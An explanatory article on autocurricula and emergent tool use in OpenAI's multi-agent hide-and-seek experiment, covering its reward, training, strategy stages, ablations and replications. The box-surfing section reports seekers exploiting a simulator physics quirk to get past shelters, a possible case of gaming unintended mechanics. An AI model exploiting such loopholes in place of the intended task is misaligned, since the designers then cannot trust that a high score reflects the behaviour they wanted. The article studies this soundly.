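# Autocurricula and emergent tool use: when competing agents change the task they are trained on

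## The hide-and-seek game, its reward and its training

An autocurriculum is a sequence of learning challenges that arises among the learners themselves rather than being set by a designer. The best-studied example is a computer game of hide-and-seek. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI put two teams of simulated agents into an arena with walls, loose boxes and ramps, and had them play one another more than a hundred million times. The hiders scored by staying out of sight, and the seekers scored by keeping the hiders in view. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Later the hiders built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get inside. Six distinct strategies emerged in all. The researchers had not programmed the agents to build anything, and the scoring rule did not refer to boxes or ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider,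 Markov and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment in full. In a shorter account for the public, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment would support some of the strategies.

The scoring rule stayed the same throughout training, but the task changed as the agents' opponents learned. A closed ring of boxes protects a hider well against seekers who can only run, but much less well against seekers who have learned to use ramps. By the end, the agents may have been pursuing the score, or concealment, which the score stands in for. Or they may have only acquired a stock of habits, such as shoving a particular box into a gap and locking it, that happened to earn points against their current opponents. Choosing between these explanations requires being precise about what earned reward and how reward changed the agents.

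### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program controls an agent, here a figure in a simulated physical world. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the simulation returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. In hide-and-seek, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with parameters that training adjusts. The network outputs a probability for each available action, so the same observation can lead to different actions. The agent needs this randomness to discover better actions.

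An episode is one play of the game. When it ends, the simulation resets every object, so shelters don't last into the next episode. Only the network's parameters carry over.

Return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted for delay. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. A reward k steps away therefore counts for γᵏ of its face value. Training aims at high return, and an action that brings no reward when the agent takes it can still be part of a policy with a very high return. Nearly everything of interest that the hiders do is of this kind.

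Self-play is training in which agents learn by playing against current or past copies of themselves, with no human teacher or fixed opponent. The opponents therefore improve as the policy improves.

### The rules

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls that agents cannot move. The layout changes from game to game, so agents gain little from memorising a route to a particular corner.

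Agents can move about, grab and carry objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Hiders can therefore lock a box to serve as a wall against the seekers for the rest of the game, or lock a ramp in a far corner so that the seekers cannot use it. Seekers can lock objects too, so the rule favours neither side.

An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its line of sight. It also has 30 range sensors that measure distances to nearby surfaces. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory of the game so far, so two hiders who close off a room together have no shared plan to consult.

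A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40 per cent are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and every agent's reward is zero. At each step after that, each hider receives +1 and each seeker −1 if no seeker can see any hider. If any seeker sees any hider, the signs are reversed.

Teammates share the same reward. Even a perfectly hidden hider receives −1 while a seeker can see one of its teammates, so a shelter that fits only one hider is of little use to a team of three. The penalty is the same whether seekers see one hider or three.

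An agent that goes outside an 18-metre square also receives a penalty of −10, which cancels the reward from ten steps of successful hiding. OpenAI added this penalty to keep the agents within a reasonable space.

The reward includes nothing else, so agents get no bonus for touching or moving a box, building, or exploring. OpenAI says agents have "no explicit incentives" to interact with objects, but they have an implicit one as soon as moving a box affects who can see whom. Hiders would receive the same +1 whether they were out of sight because of distance, a wall, a locked box or a seeker stuck in a corner.

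### What the reward adds up to

Forty per cent of 240 steps is 96, which leaves 144 scored steps. Hiders who stay out of sight throughout collect an undiscounted return of +144 each, and hiders in view throughout collect −144. In between, if the seekers have someone in view for k of the 144 steps, then (setting the penalty for leaving the arena aside)

hider's return = (144 − k) − k = 144 − 2k

and each seeker's return is the same number with the opposite sign. Hiders whom the seekers spot for 44 steps finish on +56, and the seekers on −56. Every step of exposure that a hider team avoids is worth 2, because it turns a −1 into a +1.

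Two evenly matched teams will score around zero whether both are very bad or very good, so the score is a poor measure of progress. OpenAI likewise notes that reward in games between learners can fail to show whether both sides are improving or both have stalled. A hider team might earn the same return at two points in training, months of simulated play apart, once by running away and once by building a shelter.

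Baker and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.998. At the first step, the nearest possible reward is 96 steps away and keeps 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.825, of its value. A flawless game, worth 144 without discounting, is worth about 103 at that step. With γ at 0.99, a common choice elsewhere, the nearest reward would keep only about 0.38 of its value, and the incentive to spend the opening of the game building would be a good deal weaker.

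If the hiders spend the entire preparation phase pushing boxes together, and the resulting shelter conceals them for the first 30 scored steps when they would otherwise have been in plain view, they gain 60 points undiscounted, or about 48 when discounted to the start of the episode. They lose no reward while building, because none is available during preparation, but they give up other uses of those 96 steps, such as running behind a distant wall. Building is therefore worthwhile only if the shelter later earns them more reward than the alternatives would have.

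So the incentive to build can be large, but it is delayed, which makes it hard to learn from. A hider that pushes a box into a doorway at step 40 receives no reward for another 56 steps, and by then it has taken dozens of other actions that might equally have led to the reward.

### How the training worked

A single neural network played every agent on both teams. Each agent's observation included its role, hider or seeker, and the network's behaviour depended on that role and everything else the agent could perceive. Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own parameters. All six strategies still appeared, though training took more games, so the result did not depend on sharing parameters. Sharing does complicate claims about what "the hiders" wanted, because the hiders and seekers in the main experiments are the same network with a different label in the input, and any aim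 attributed to that network has to switch with the label.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. The current policy plays a large batch of games. For each action, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on this adjustment. If the limit is 20 per cent, for example, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more probable than it was when the batch began, raising its probability further does not improve the algorithm's objective for that batch. The slightly changed network then plays the next batch, and the process repeats.

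Training uses a separate value network to judge whether things went better than expected. The network predicts the return from the current situation. Unlike the policy, it receives the full state of the game, including objects and agents behind walls. It does not choose actions and is not used after training.

It would be natural to regard the value network as a piece of bookkeeping, but the numbers suggest that it carries much of the load. PPO as Baker and colleagues used it builds the advantage of an action from a series of surprises. The surprise at step t is

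δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V(s) is the value network's forecast in state s. In words, it is the reward just received plus the new forecast, minus the old forecast. The advantage of an action is the surprise at that step plus the later surprises, each shrunk by a further factor of γλ, with λ set at 0.95. A surprise 96 steps later thus enters with a weight of (0.998 × 0.95)⁹⁶, which is about 0.006. The points that a shelter eventually earns have almost no direct influence on the early shove that began it. The shove gets its credit by another route: the box closes a gap, the forecast rises there and then, and the rise counts as a surprise at nearly full weight. For that to happen, the value network must already have picked up from earlier games that closed gaps go with good scores.

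One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this account. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value network to what the agent itself could observe, training never got past the third of the six strategies. A plausible explanation, though the experiment doesn't establish it, is that one hider's field of view doesn't show whether a room is sealed or nearly sealed, so the network's forecast can't reflect the difference.

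Reward acted on the policy only through updates to its parameters, which affects what it could mean for these agents to pursue reward. In the middle of a game, a trained hider has its observations and its memory, but no running score. If it is pursuing anything, the pursuit lies in what a very long series of small updates left in the network.

With the standard settings, training took 132.3 million episodes to reach the fourth strategy, in which hiders lock the ramps away before the seekers can get to them. At 240 steps an episode, that is about 31.7 billion steps. This took 34 hours, with many simulations running in parallel and together completing over a thousand games per second.

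OpenAI obtained this large-scale result with private software, so it might have depended on an unreported detail of the training system. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) makes that much less likely. It reports a replication on a separately written large-scale training system, with the same environment, policy model and PPO settings. The agents learned to run and chase, then to build shelters from locked boxes, then to use ramps, and then to lock them. They reached ramp locking up to five times faster than in the original report, but the speed comparison is only rough because OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it had used. The replication covers four of the six strategies and is not fully independent, since Yi Wu is an author of both papers. Still, the sequence evidently doesn't depend on OpenAI's private code. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with one hider, one seeker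 and an agent that starts out pretrained.

Mei and colleagues also made the game harder by doubling the size of the playing area while keeping the episode length the same. Hiders then had to search more ground for boxes and ramps within the same preparation phase. The reward rule, objects and actions did not change, but with the same computing resources, training took almost twice as long to produce ramp locking.

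## How one agent's learning changes another agent's task

In hide-and-seek, an agent's task can get harder because its opponents learn, even when the game's settings stay the same. Doubling the size of the arena also made the task harder, but in that case researchers had changed the game itself.

Let s be the state of the simulated world: where everyone is, where the boxes and ramps are, and what is locked. Let s′ be the state one step later. The simulation has a fixed rule for getting from one to the other. Write it T(s′|s, aᵢ, a_others), the probability of s′ given the state, agent i's action and everybody else's actions. Agent i controls only aᵢ, so the world as agent i meets it is an average over what the others might do:

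Pᵢ(s′|s, aᵢ) = Σ π_others(a_others|s) · T(s′|s, aᵢ, a_others)

The sum is over every combination of actions the other agents can take, and π_others(a_others|s) is the probability that their policies produce that combination in state s. The textbook chapter *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games* (2024) gives essentially this formula for agents that each learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. Hide-and-seek agents act on a partial view and a memory rather than on the full state, so their notation is more complicated, but the same argument applies.

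Training changes Pᵢ because Pᵢ depends on the other agents' policies, π_others, while T and the reward rule stay fixed. Suppose a hider sits inside a closed ring of boxes, and a seeker stands next to a ramp that leans against the ring. If the seeker climbs the ramp, it sees the hider with probability 0.9. If it doesn't climb, the hider stays hidden. An untrained seeker that climbs 1 per cent of the time gives the hider a 0.009 probability of being seen at that step. A trained seeker that climbs 80 per cent of the time raises that probability to 0.72. Sitting still is now eighty times as risky for the hider, although the 0.9, which is part of T, has not changed.

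Researchers call this non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that if the other agents stopped learning, Pᵢ would stop changing and ordinary single-agent methods would be enough. The agent would then be looking for a best response, the policy that earns the highest return against those particular opponents. When the opponents learn, the best response changes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can then change even if its own policy and the simulation stay the same.

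A lone learner has a milder version of the problem, because its forecasts of future reward depend on its own behaviour, which changes during training. With several learners, the whole environment seems to change. The usual conditions for convergence are then generally not enough, and existing proofs cover only restricted cases, such as games with two agents and two actions each. Hide-and-seek falls well outside those cases, so theory doesn't guarantee that its training will settle or produce new behaviour.

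The shift affects the value network described earlier, which predicts return as if every agent will keep behaving as it does now. After training has linked sealed rooms with good scores, the predictions hold only while seekers can't climb. Once seekers learn to climb, hiders in sealed rooms repeatedly score worse than predicted, and the network's predictions fall until they also depend on where the ramps are. From then on, locking a ramp immediately raises the predicted return.

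### What survives the reset

Opponents also change an agent's situation within a single game by moving or locking objects. When a hider locks a ramp, the state s changes to include a locked ramp, and the seekers can no longer bring that ramp to the shelter. They lose this option immediately, even though T and every agent's policy stay the same.

When hiders lock the ramps, seekers lose the use of them only until the game resets. If seekers find the ramps locked in ten million consecutive games, the hiders have locked them again in each one. If the hiders lost this tendency, the ramps would be free in the next game.

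A locked ramp affects what the seekers learn only through how often they encounter one, which the hiders' policy determines. By contrast, organisms can make lasting changes to their surroundings, a process biologists call niche construction. These changes can affect their descendants without each generation having to repeat the work.

### Leibo and colleagues' account

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They begin with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The solution is to put stones all along the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Without such rivals, researchers who want more capable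 agents have to keep designing new environments by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem".

An autocurriculum is a self-generated sequence of challenges. A challenge is a change in how well an agent's current policy does compared with its alternatives. If seekers somehow became better against every hider policy by the same amount, hiders would be worse off but would have nothing new to learn, so by this definition they would face no challenge. Seekers' use of ramps does create a challenge, because it hurts plain shelters far more than shelters whose builders have locked the ramps. A challenge can also be an opportunity, as when an animal reaches an uninhabited island and can forage in ways that competitors ruled out on the mainland.

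Reinforcement learning usually treats exploration as giving up known reward to try something else. Leibo and colleagues describe an alternative, "exploration by exploitation". An agent that always does what currently looks best will still end up in new situations, because the other agents keep changing what is best.

Seekers' use of ramps in hide-and-seek also depended on chance. Some seeker had to push a ramp against a shelter before training could reinforce doing so, and that first push needed the randomness built into the policies. The training settings in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* help preserve this randomness by putting a small weight, 0.01, on keeping the action probabilities spread out. The opponents' learning changes how much a chance action helps. A seeker that happens to push a ramp around gains little against hiders in the open, but it may gain a lot against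 hiders in a shelter.

Leibo and colleagues call challenges from rivals exogenous and challenges from within a group endogenous. Herders who share a pasture face an endogenous challenge. Each gains by grazing more animals, but together they ruin the grass. They can agree to punish overgrazing, but punishing is a burden on whoever does it and everyone would rather leave it to somebody else, so solving the first problem creates another. In hide-and-seek, the pressure to change strategy comes mainly from the rival team. The shared reward removes most of the conflict between teammates, but they can still get in each other's way, and this miscoordination is also an endogenous challenge.

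Leibo and colleagues also distinguish a strategic choice, such as hiding in a fort, from its implementation, a long series of small pushes, turns and grabs that an agent may need millions of games to learn. When the seekers change strategy, the hiders' best response changes, and so does the skill they have to learn. These changes are supposed to help rivals keep improving when they would otherwise get stuck. A hider that runs well may be unable to improve through any small change in behavior. If the seekers then get better at catching runners, a clumsy attempt at a barricade may for the first time compare well with running, and the hider can start learning from there.

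But this distinction comes from how observers describe the behavior. The hide-and-seek network outputs movements, grabs and locks without needing a separate component that first selects a strategy such as building a fort.

Leibo and colleagues took the idea of the arms race from evolutionary biology. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs argued that an adaptation in predators may change the selection pressure on their prey, that the prey's counter-adaptation may do the same to the predators, and that the exchange can escalate. Under their "life-dinner principle", a lineage under strong selection, such as hares running for their lives, may out-evolve one under weak selection, such as foxes running only for their dinner. The reward in hide-and-seek has no such imbalance, because at every scored step each seeker loses exactly what each hider gains.

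A counter-adaptation need not be a new one, however. It may be something the lineage, or the network, has tried before.

### An invented example that can settle or cycle

The numbers below are invented. They give the hiders' average reward per scored step for three hider strategies against two seeker strategies. The seekers' reward is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Hiders' strategy | Against chasing | Against ramp use |
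|---|---|---|
| Running | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Fort | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Fort with locked ramps | +0.6 | x |

When the seekers chase, locking the ramps lowers the hiders' payoff by 0.2, because hauling ramps leaves them less time to build the fort. The unknown x is the hiders' payoff when they lock the ramps and the seekers go for the ramps anyway.

Suppose the teams take turns, each switching to its best response. At first the hiders run, the seekers chase, and the hiders earn −0.6. Building a fort raises the hiders' payoff to +0.8, so they switch to that. The seekers can lower it to −0.4 by using ramps instead of chasing, so they switch to ramps. The hiders' best response is then to lock the ramps, which earns them x.

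Whether the teams change strategy again depends on x. Hiders who lock the ramps earn 0.6 if seekers chase and x if seekers go for the ramps. If x = 0.5, seekers do better to keep going for the ramps. Hiders do better to keep locking them, since a plain fort would earn −0.4 against ramp use. Play therefore settles on locked ramps against ramp use, a Nash equilibrium in which neither team gains by changing strategy alone, and the autocurriculum ends after three changes.

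If x = 0.7, the seekers go back to chasing, and the hiders earn 0.6. But a plain fort earns 0.8 against chasers, so the hiders stop locking the ramps. The seekers then return to the ramps, the hiders lock them again, and the hiders' reward keeps cycling through 0.8, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. Each switch improves a team's result against its current opponents, yet after four switches both teams are back where they started. A difference of 0.2 in one cell of the table determines whether the teams stop switching or cycle forever.

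Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a general account of the difference for games in which both players choose from the same set of policies. Let φ(v, w) be how well policy v does against policy w. The game is transitive if every policy has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, a policy that beats the latest opponent also beats everyone that opponent could beat. A game is cyclic if each policy's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play relies on the transitive part, so when the cyclic part is large, a long series of local improvements can produce no overall progress.

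The endless loop in the example also depends on the teams switching strategy completely at every turn, whereas real training moves in small steps. With x = 0.7 there is still an equilibrium, but it is mixed. Hiders lock the ramps in 12 games out of 13, seekers chase in 11 out of 13, and the hiders average about 0.62. Some gradual learners do reach such an equilibrium. In the textbook's demonstration, two agents learning rock-paper-scissors with an algorithm called WoLF-PHC cycle through strategies for a while and end up playing each move a third of the time. Gradual learning is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a game as large as hide-and-seek.

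### Forgetting and old opponents

In the x = 0.7 loop, the hiders stop locking ramps because doing so lowers their reward against chasers. Because one set of parameters holds everything the network has learned, the updates that stop the hiders from locking ramps may also erode their ability to do it. When ramp use returns, they may have to relearn the skill from scratch or close to it.

Forgetting can also make agents cycle through strategies even when the game's payoffs contain no cycle. A defence that no opponent has tested for millions of games can decay, and then the attack it used to stop works again. Leibo and colleagues warn that long-extinct traits can reappear this way, but they consider some forgetting harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered several sequences familiar to human experts and later dropped some of them for its own variations, presumably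 because these were better.

The usual remedy is to keep old opponents and continue playing against them. Suppose the hiders in the example meet chasers and ramp users equally often. A plain fort then averages 0.2 and a fort with locked ramps averages 0.65, so locking is clearly better. Locking remains the best response as long as ramp users make up more than 2/13 (about 15 per cent) of the opponents, so keeping a fairly small number of old ramp users would stop the hiders from dropping the defence.

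The idea goes back to fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player responds to the whole record of the other's past moves. In a textbook example using rock-paper-scissors, both players choose rock once, paper three times and scissors five times before returning to rock. The runs get longer and the players never stop switching, but the share of each move over the whole history approaches a third. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, these shares always converge to an equilibrium.

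Large systems keep a pool of earlier networks instead of a record of moves. According to *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019), AlphaGo added its current policy to the pool every 500 iterations and drew its training opponents from there. The aim was to keep the policy from overfitting to its latest opponent.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticizes training against an even mixture of all past policies because it spends computing time on many opponents that are too weak to teach the agent anything. The Elo system, which rates chess players, helps to explain why. Under Elo, the chance q of winning follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between two ratings. The slope of that curve determines how much a small improvement raises the chance of winning, and it is proportional to q(1 − q). This product is 0.25 against an equal opponent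 and about 0.01 against one the agent already beats 99 per cent of the time, so a game against the weaker opponent gives a signal about 25 times weaker.

Prioritised schemes therefore choose opponents according to q, the agent's probability of beating them. One option weights each opponent by q(1 − q), which favours those of similar strength and matches the slope of the Elo curve. Another uses (1 − q)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. This second weighting also protects against forgetting, because an old opponent that starts winning again is chosen more often.

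Balduzzi and colleagues found some direct evidence that populations help. They compared training methods on two games in which players divide limited resources between contests, chosen because they are highly cyclic. Training against a population did far better than plain self-play. An even mixture of past agents did about as well as a mixture weighted by the population's equilibrium, and a method that trained agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses did best. Self-play is near its worst in such cyclic games, so the gain may be much smaller elsewhere.

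The hide-and-seek agents seem to have trained without a pool. The machines that generated their training games ran the current policy, and the system used each fragment of play for at most four optimisation steps before discarding it. The agents still developed new strategies instead of cycling among the first few. Perhaps the payoffs when they changed strategy resembled the x = 0.5 case more than the x = 0.7 case, or perhaps the random layouts kept the games varied enough to preserve older skills, but the run alone isn't enough to tell which.

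### Why the reward curve is a poor guide

A level score can hide progress because, in the transitive formula, adding the same amount to both ratings leaves φ unchanged. In the settled version of the example, the hiders earn 0.5 per step. Suppose they then learn to close their forts sooner, which raises their score by 0.1, while the seekers learn to search faster, which lowers it by 0.1. Both teams have improved, but the curve stays flat because the hiders still earn 0.5 per step.

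Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) applies the idea to evolving robots.

A rising reward curve is also an unreliable sign of new learning. In the x = 0.7 loop, the hiders' reward jumps from −0.4 to +0.7 once every round. They learn something new the first time, but after that they are relearning a skill they had before.

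A better test is to play agents against opponents from earlier and later in training, as researchers do in a master tournament. In the loop, this test would reveal when the hiders go back to plain forts. At that point, their reward against current opponents rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but their lowest expected reward across the two kinds of seeker drops from 0.6 to −0.4.

The dominance tournament in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) is stricter. A new strategy counts as progress only if it beats every earlier strategy on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that began with rock would stop at paper, because scissors beats paper but loses to rock. In the paper, each comparison between two simulated robots took 288 games.

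Ratings such as Elo give a quicker comparison with past versions, but they assign each agent a single number, and in a purely cyclic game those numbers don't show who beats whom. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also points out that a higher rating may come from a new skill or from an old one carried out better. The researchers therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved in hide-and-seek and how many ended up locked.

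## The six stages of strategy and the conditions they needed

OpenAI's researchers used records of moved and locked objects to estimate when the play changed. The records covered both the preparation phase and the whole game, and were averaged over three separate training runs. These statistics alone don't identify a strategy, since a box that has moved five metres may have gone towards a shelter or away from one. The names of the six stages come from watching games, and the statistics show when each new behaviour became common.

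### From running to locked ramps

At first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away, both crudely. Hiders also try to get behind walls and loose objects, but this cover fails once a seeker walks around it, so it becomes less useful as the seekers get better at chasing.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build shelters. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* traces a sample game in which they spend the preparation phase building a fort from three boxes and then stay inside it, and the seekers find no way in for the rest of the game. The statistics also show hiders moving and locking boxes during preparation much more than before. Because the hiders have stopped running, skill at chasing now brings the seekers very little reward.

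After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get into forts. In the sample game for this stage, the hiders close themselves in with two boxes and a wall. When preparation ends, a seeker drags a ramp to the fort and uses it to get in. Ramp movement after preparation rises as the seekers learn this strategy. How well a fort protects the hiders now depends on whether the seekers can reach a ramp.

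The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million more episodes. They dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area during preparation, locked them there, and built their fort a safe distance away. The best marker of this stage is the number of ramps locked when preparation ends, because total ramp movement rises no matter which team moves them.

The seekers took 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps, and the hiders took only 10 million more to learn to counter them. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the hiders already knew how to carry and lock boxes and only had to do the same to ramps. The seekers had no comparable skill to start from, and they gained nothing until they had moved a ramp to the right spot and climbed it.

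A simpler version of the game suggests that the purpose of each move recurs more than the movements themselves. This "quadrant" version has one fixed room with one or two doors, two boxes inside the room, and a single ramp. Hiders can lock the boxes but not the ramp. They still go from running away to barricading the doors, and the seekers still learn to climb in with the ramp. Because the hiders can't lock the ramp, they then pull it into the room before they block the doors. In one sample game, one hider fetches the ramp while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate.

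### Box surfing and the reply to it

With the ramps locked far away, the seekers seemed to have no tools left, and the researchers believed that the sequence had ended. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, but not the next move. It appeared after 380 million episodes in total, about 270 million after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. If training had stopped at 200 million episodes, the researchers would have seen only four stages and a game that appeared to have settled.

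Locking a ramp stops it from moving, but a seeker can still climb it. The seekers learned to bring an unlocked box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. They then rode, or "surfed", the box to the shelter and jumped inside. This works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and an agent gripping the box beneath it takes the box along. Surfing made every unlocked box a threat to the hiders, including boxes they had no use for. The next section discusses whether it is a flaw in the simulation or a legitimate discovery.

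Surfing appears in the statistics only as a slight increase in box movement after preparation, which is weak evidence because seekers could always push boxes around. The hiders' response is easier to see, because they began locking all the boxes before building their shelter and the number of boxes locked during preparation rose.

This defence takes more work than any before it. A lone hider facing nine boxes and two ramps has 96 preparation steps, fewer than nine per object, to lock everything and get into a shelter. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. This is evidence that they divided the work, though far from perfectly, since two fully efficient hiders might have locked twice as many boxes as one. Part of the shortfall may be because some games contain only three boxes, which one hider may manage alone.

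The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found a defence against surfing. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before locking every box. So a team's reward can fall even as it learns a useful new skill.

### Scale

The default run used a network of 1.6 million parameters and reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. But the stage-by-stage account adds up to only about 110 million episodes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from variation between runs or a stricter rule for when a stage counts as reached, so the episode counts for the stages are best read as approximate. At the default run's pace, box surfing would have appeared after about four days.

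The researchers also varied the batch size, which is the amount of play used for each update of the network. The default is 64,000 fragments of ten steps each, or 640,000 steps. With 32,000 fragments, training needed about the same number of episodes but took more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000, it never converged, according to the paper. OpenAI writes more cautiously in its public account that these runs never reached the fourth stage "in the allotted number of episodes", so longer runs might have reached it.

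Neither account explains why small batches fail, but it may be partly because useful accidents are rare. The default batch holds as many steps as one agent takes in about 2,700 complete games, and the smallest holds about 330 games' worth. If an agent does something useful with a ramp in one game out of a thousand, the default batch will contain two or three examples on average, and most of the smallest batches will contain none. Most updates to the network will then use data that lacks the useful behaviour, and any slight tendency towards it may be lost before another example appears.

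### Variety

One would expect a narrower range of games to be easier to master. In hide-and-seek, narrowing the range brought the sequence to an early stop. Baker and colleagues held the batch size constant and removed sources of variety step by step:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
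| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Walls had the most effect on how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared even in one-on-one games with a fixed set of boxes, so the sequence doesn't depend on teamwork. Without walls, varied teams got through four stages and single agents only two. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders ran away with a box as a shield and never built a proper fort.

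The table doesn't show the effect of varied starting positions on their own, because the researchers fixed the positions only in the last row, where they had already removed everything else. They also didn't try a single fixed arrangement of walls in the main game.

Walls may matter because they make some games much easier than others. A hider can close off a room with one narrow doorway by putting a single box in the right place, but on an open floor it has to fit several boxes together before any of them is much use. If layouts vary, some games will begin with a shelter almost finished, and a hider can learn from those games that a closed space is useful. Baker and colleagues make only the general point that very few sequences of actions with tools increase the reward, and that variety helps the agents find them.

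The design of the boxes and locks also strongly affected whether the agents could learn to build. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could greatly increase the amount of play that training needed.

### A forecast that spans the preparation phase

When the value network saw only what the agent could see, training never got past ramp use. Training had the same computing budget as in the default run, so the result may reflect much slower learning rather than a fixed limit.

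As the first section showed, an action gets almost no direct credit for a reward that arrives 96 steps later. The training system weakens the link further by cutting play into windows of 160 steps and giving each action direct credit only for rewards in its own window. A window that opens at the start of a game covers the 96 preparation steps and 64 scored steps. If the hiders stay out of sight for all 64, those points together add only about 0.11 to the credit for the first action.

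The problem is worse in every second game. Two games of 240 steps fill exactly three windows, so if the windows follow one another without a break, as the paper's description implies, the middle one contains the last 80 steps of one game and the first 80 of the next. That window ends before scoring starts in the second game, at step 96. A hider who pushes a box into a doorway at step 40 of that game therefore gets no direct credit from the points the box later earns, and all of the credit has to come from a rise in the forecast.

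This is an inference from the published settings that Baker and colleagues don't draw. It fits the poor results with the restricted value network, but it doesn't explain why that training stopped after the third stage in particular, since forts also depend on preparation.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, studied the problem of distant rewards in a much smaller game. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player earns a point only by winning every round, and any loss or draw ends the game. If both players choose at random, the chance of a point is one in 3ⁿ, which for ten rounds is one in 59,049. The number of games the players need to learn the right values grows exponentially with n if they always start from the first round, but only in proportion to n if they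 practise the last round first, then the last two, and so on.

The method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea stores situations from earlier play and starts 70 per cent of new games from one of them. It chooses a situation s with a probability proportional to the weight

w(s) = α · (average recent change in the forecast for s)² + (disagreement between the two players' forecasts for s)

where α sets the balance between the two terms and "disagreement" is the variance of the two forecasts, with one player's sign reversed so that they ought to match. A high weight means that the forecasts for that situation are still moving or still uncertain, so there is probably something left to learn there.

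They tried this on a quadrant game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents went through all four stages with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed with the same learning algorithm. While forts were emerging, the method mostly chose situations in which the hiders were already inside the room. While ramp use was emerging, it favoured situations with the seeker close to the walls. The agents learned faster when more of their games began near the point where a new strategy would be rewarded, which fits the explanation above for the effect of random walls. However, an algorithm chose the starting points, so the opponents' learning supplied only part of the curriculum.

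### Attempts to repeat the result

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is also a partial replication, since its ordinary self-play runs produced the same four stages. Yi Wu, who co-wrote the original paper, worked on both this experiment and the replication by Mei and colleagues described in the first section. Neither study reports box surfing or the defence against it, so the evidence for the last two stages still comes only from OpenAI's own experiments, which reached all six stages under several different settings.

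Kamal, Niazi and Afzal worked independently of OpenAI on *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), but they changed too much of the original experiment for theirs to be a conclusive replication. Their agents fly, so they replaced ramps with rooms that have doors and windows. They trained the hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing an opening, guidance that the original experiment left out. They report chasing and fort building. They also count ramp use as achieved because seekers learned to rise or sink through a window, though this involves no tool.

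Kamal and colleagues also claim a large gain in speed, but they compare 2.3 million steps for their shelters to appear with 25 million episodes, or about 6 billion steps, in the original. Even in the same unit, the comparison would mean little because their setup had extra rewards and a different game. Their control run is more informative. Without the graded levels, hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps, as one would expect from the original, where running lasted far longer than that.

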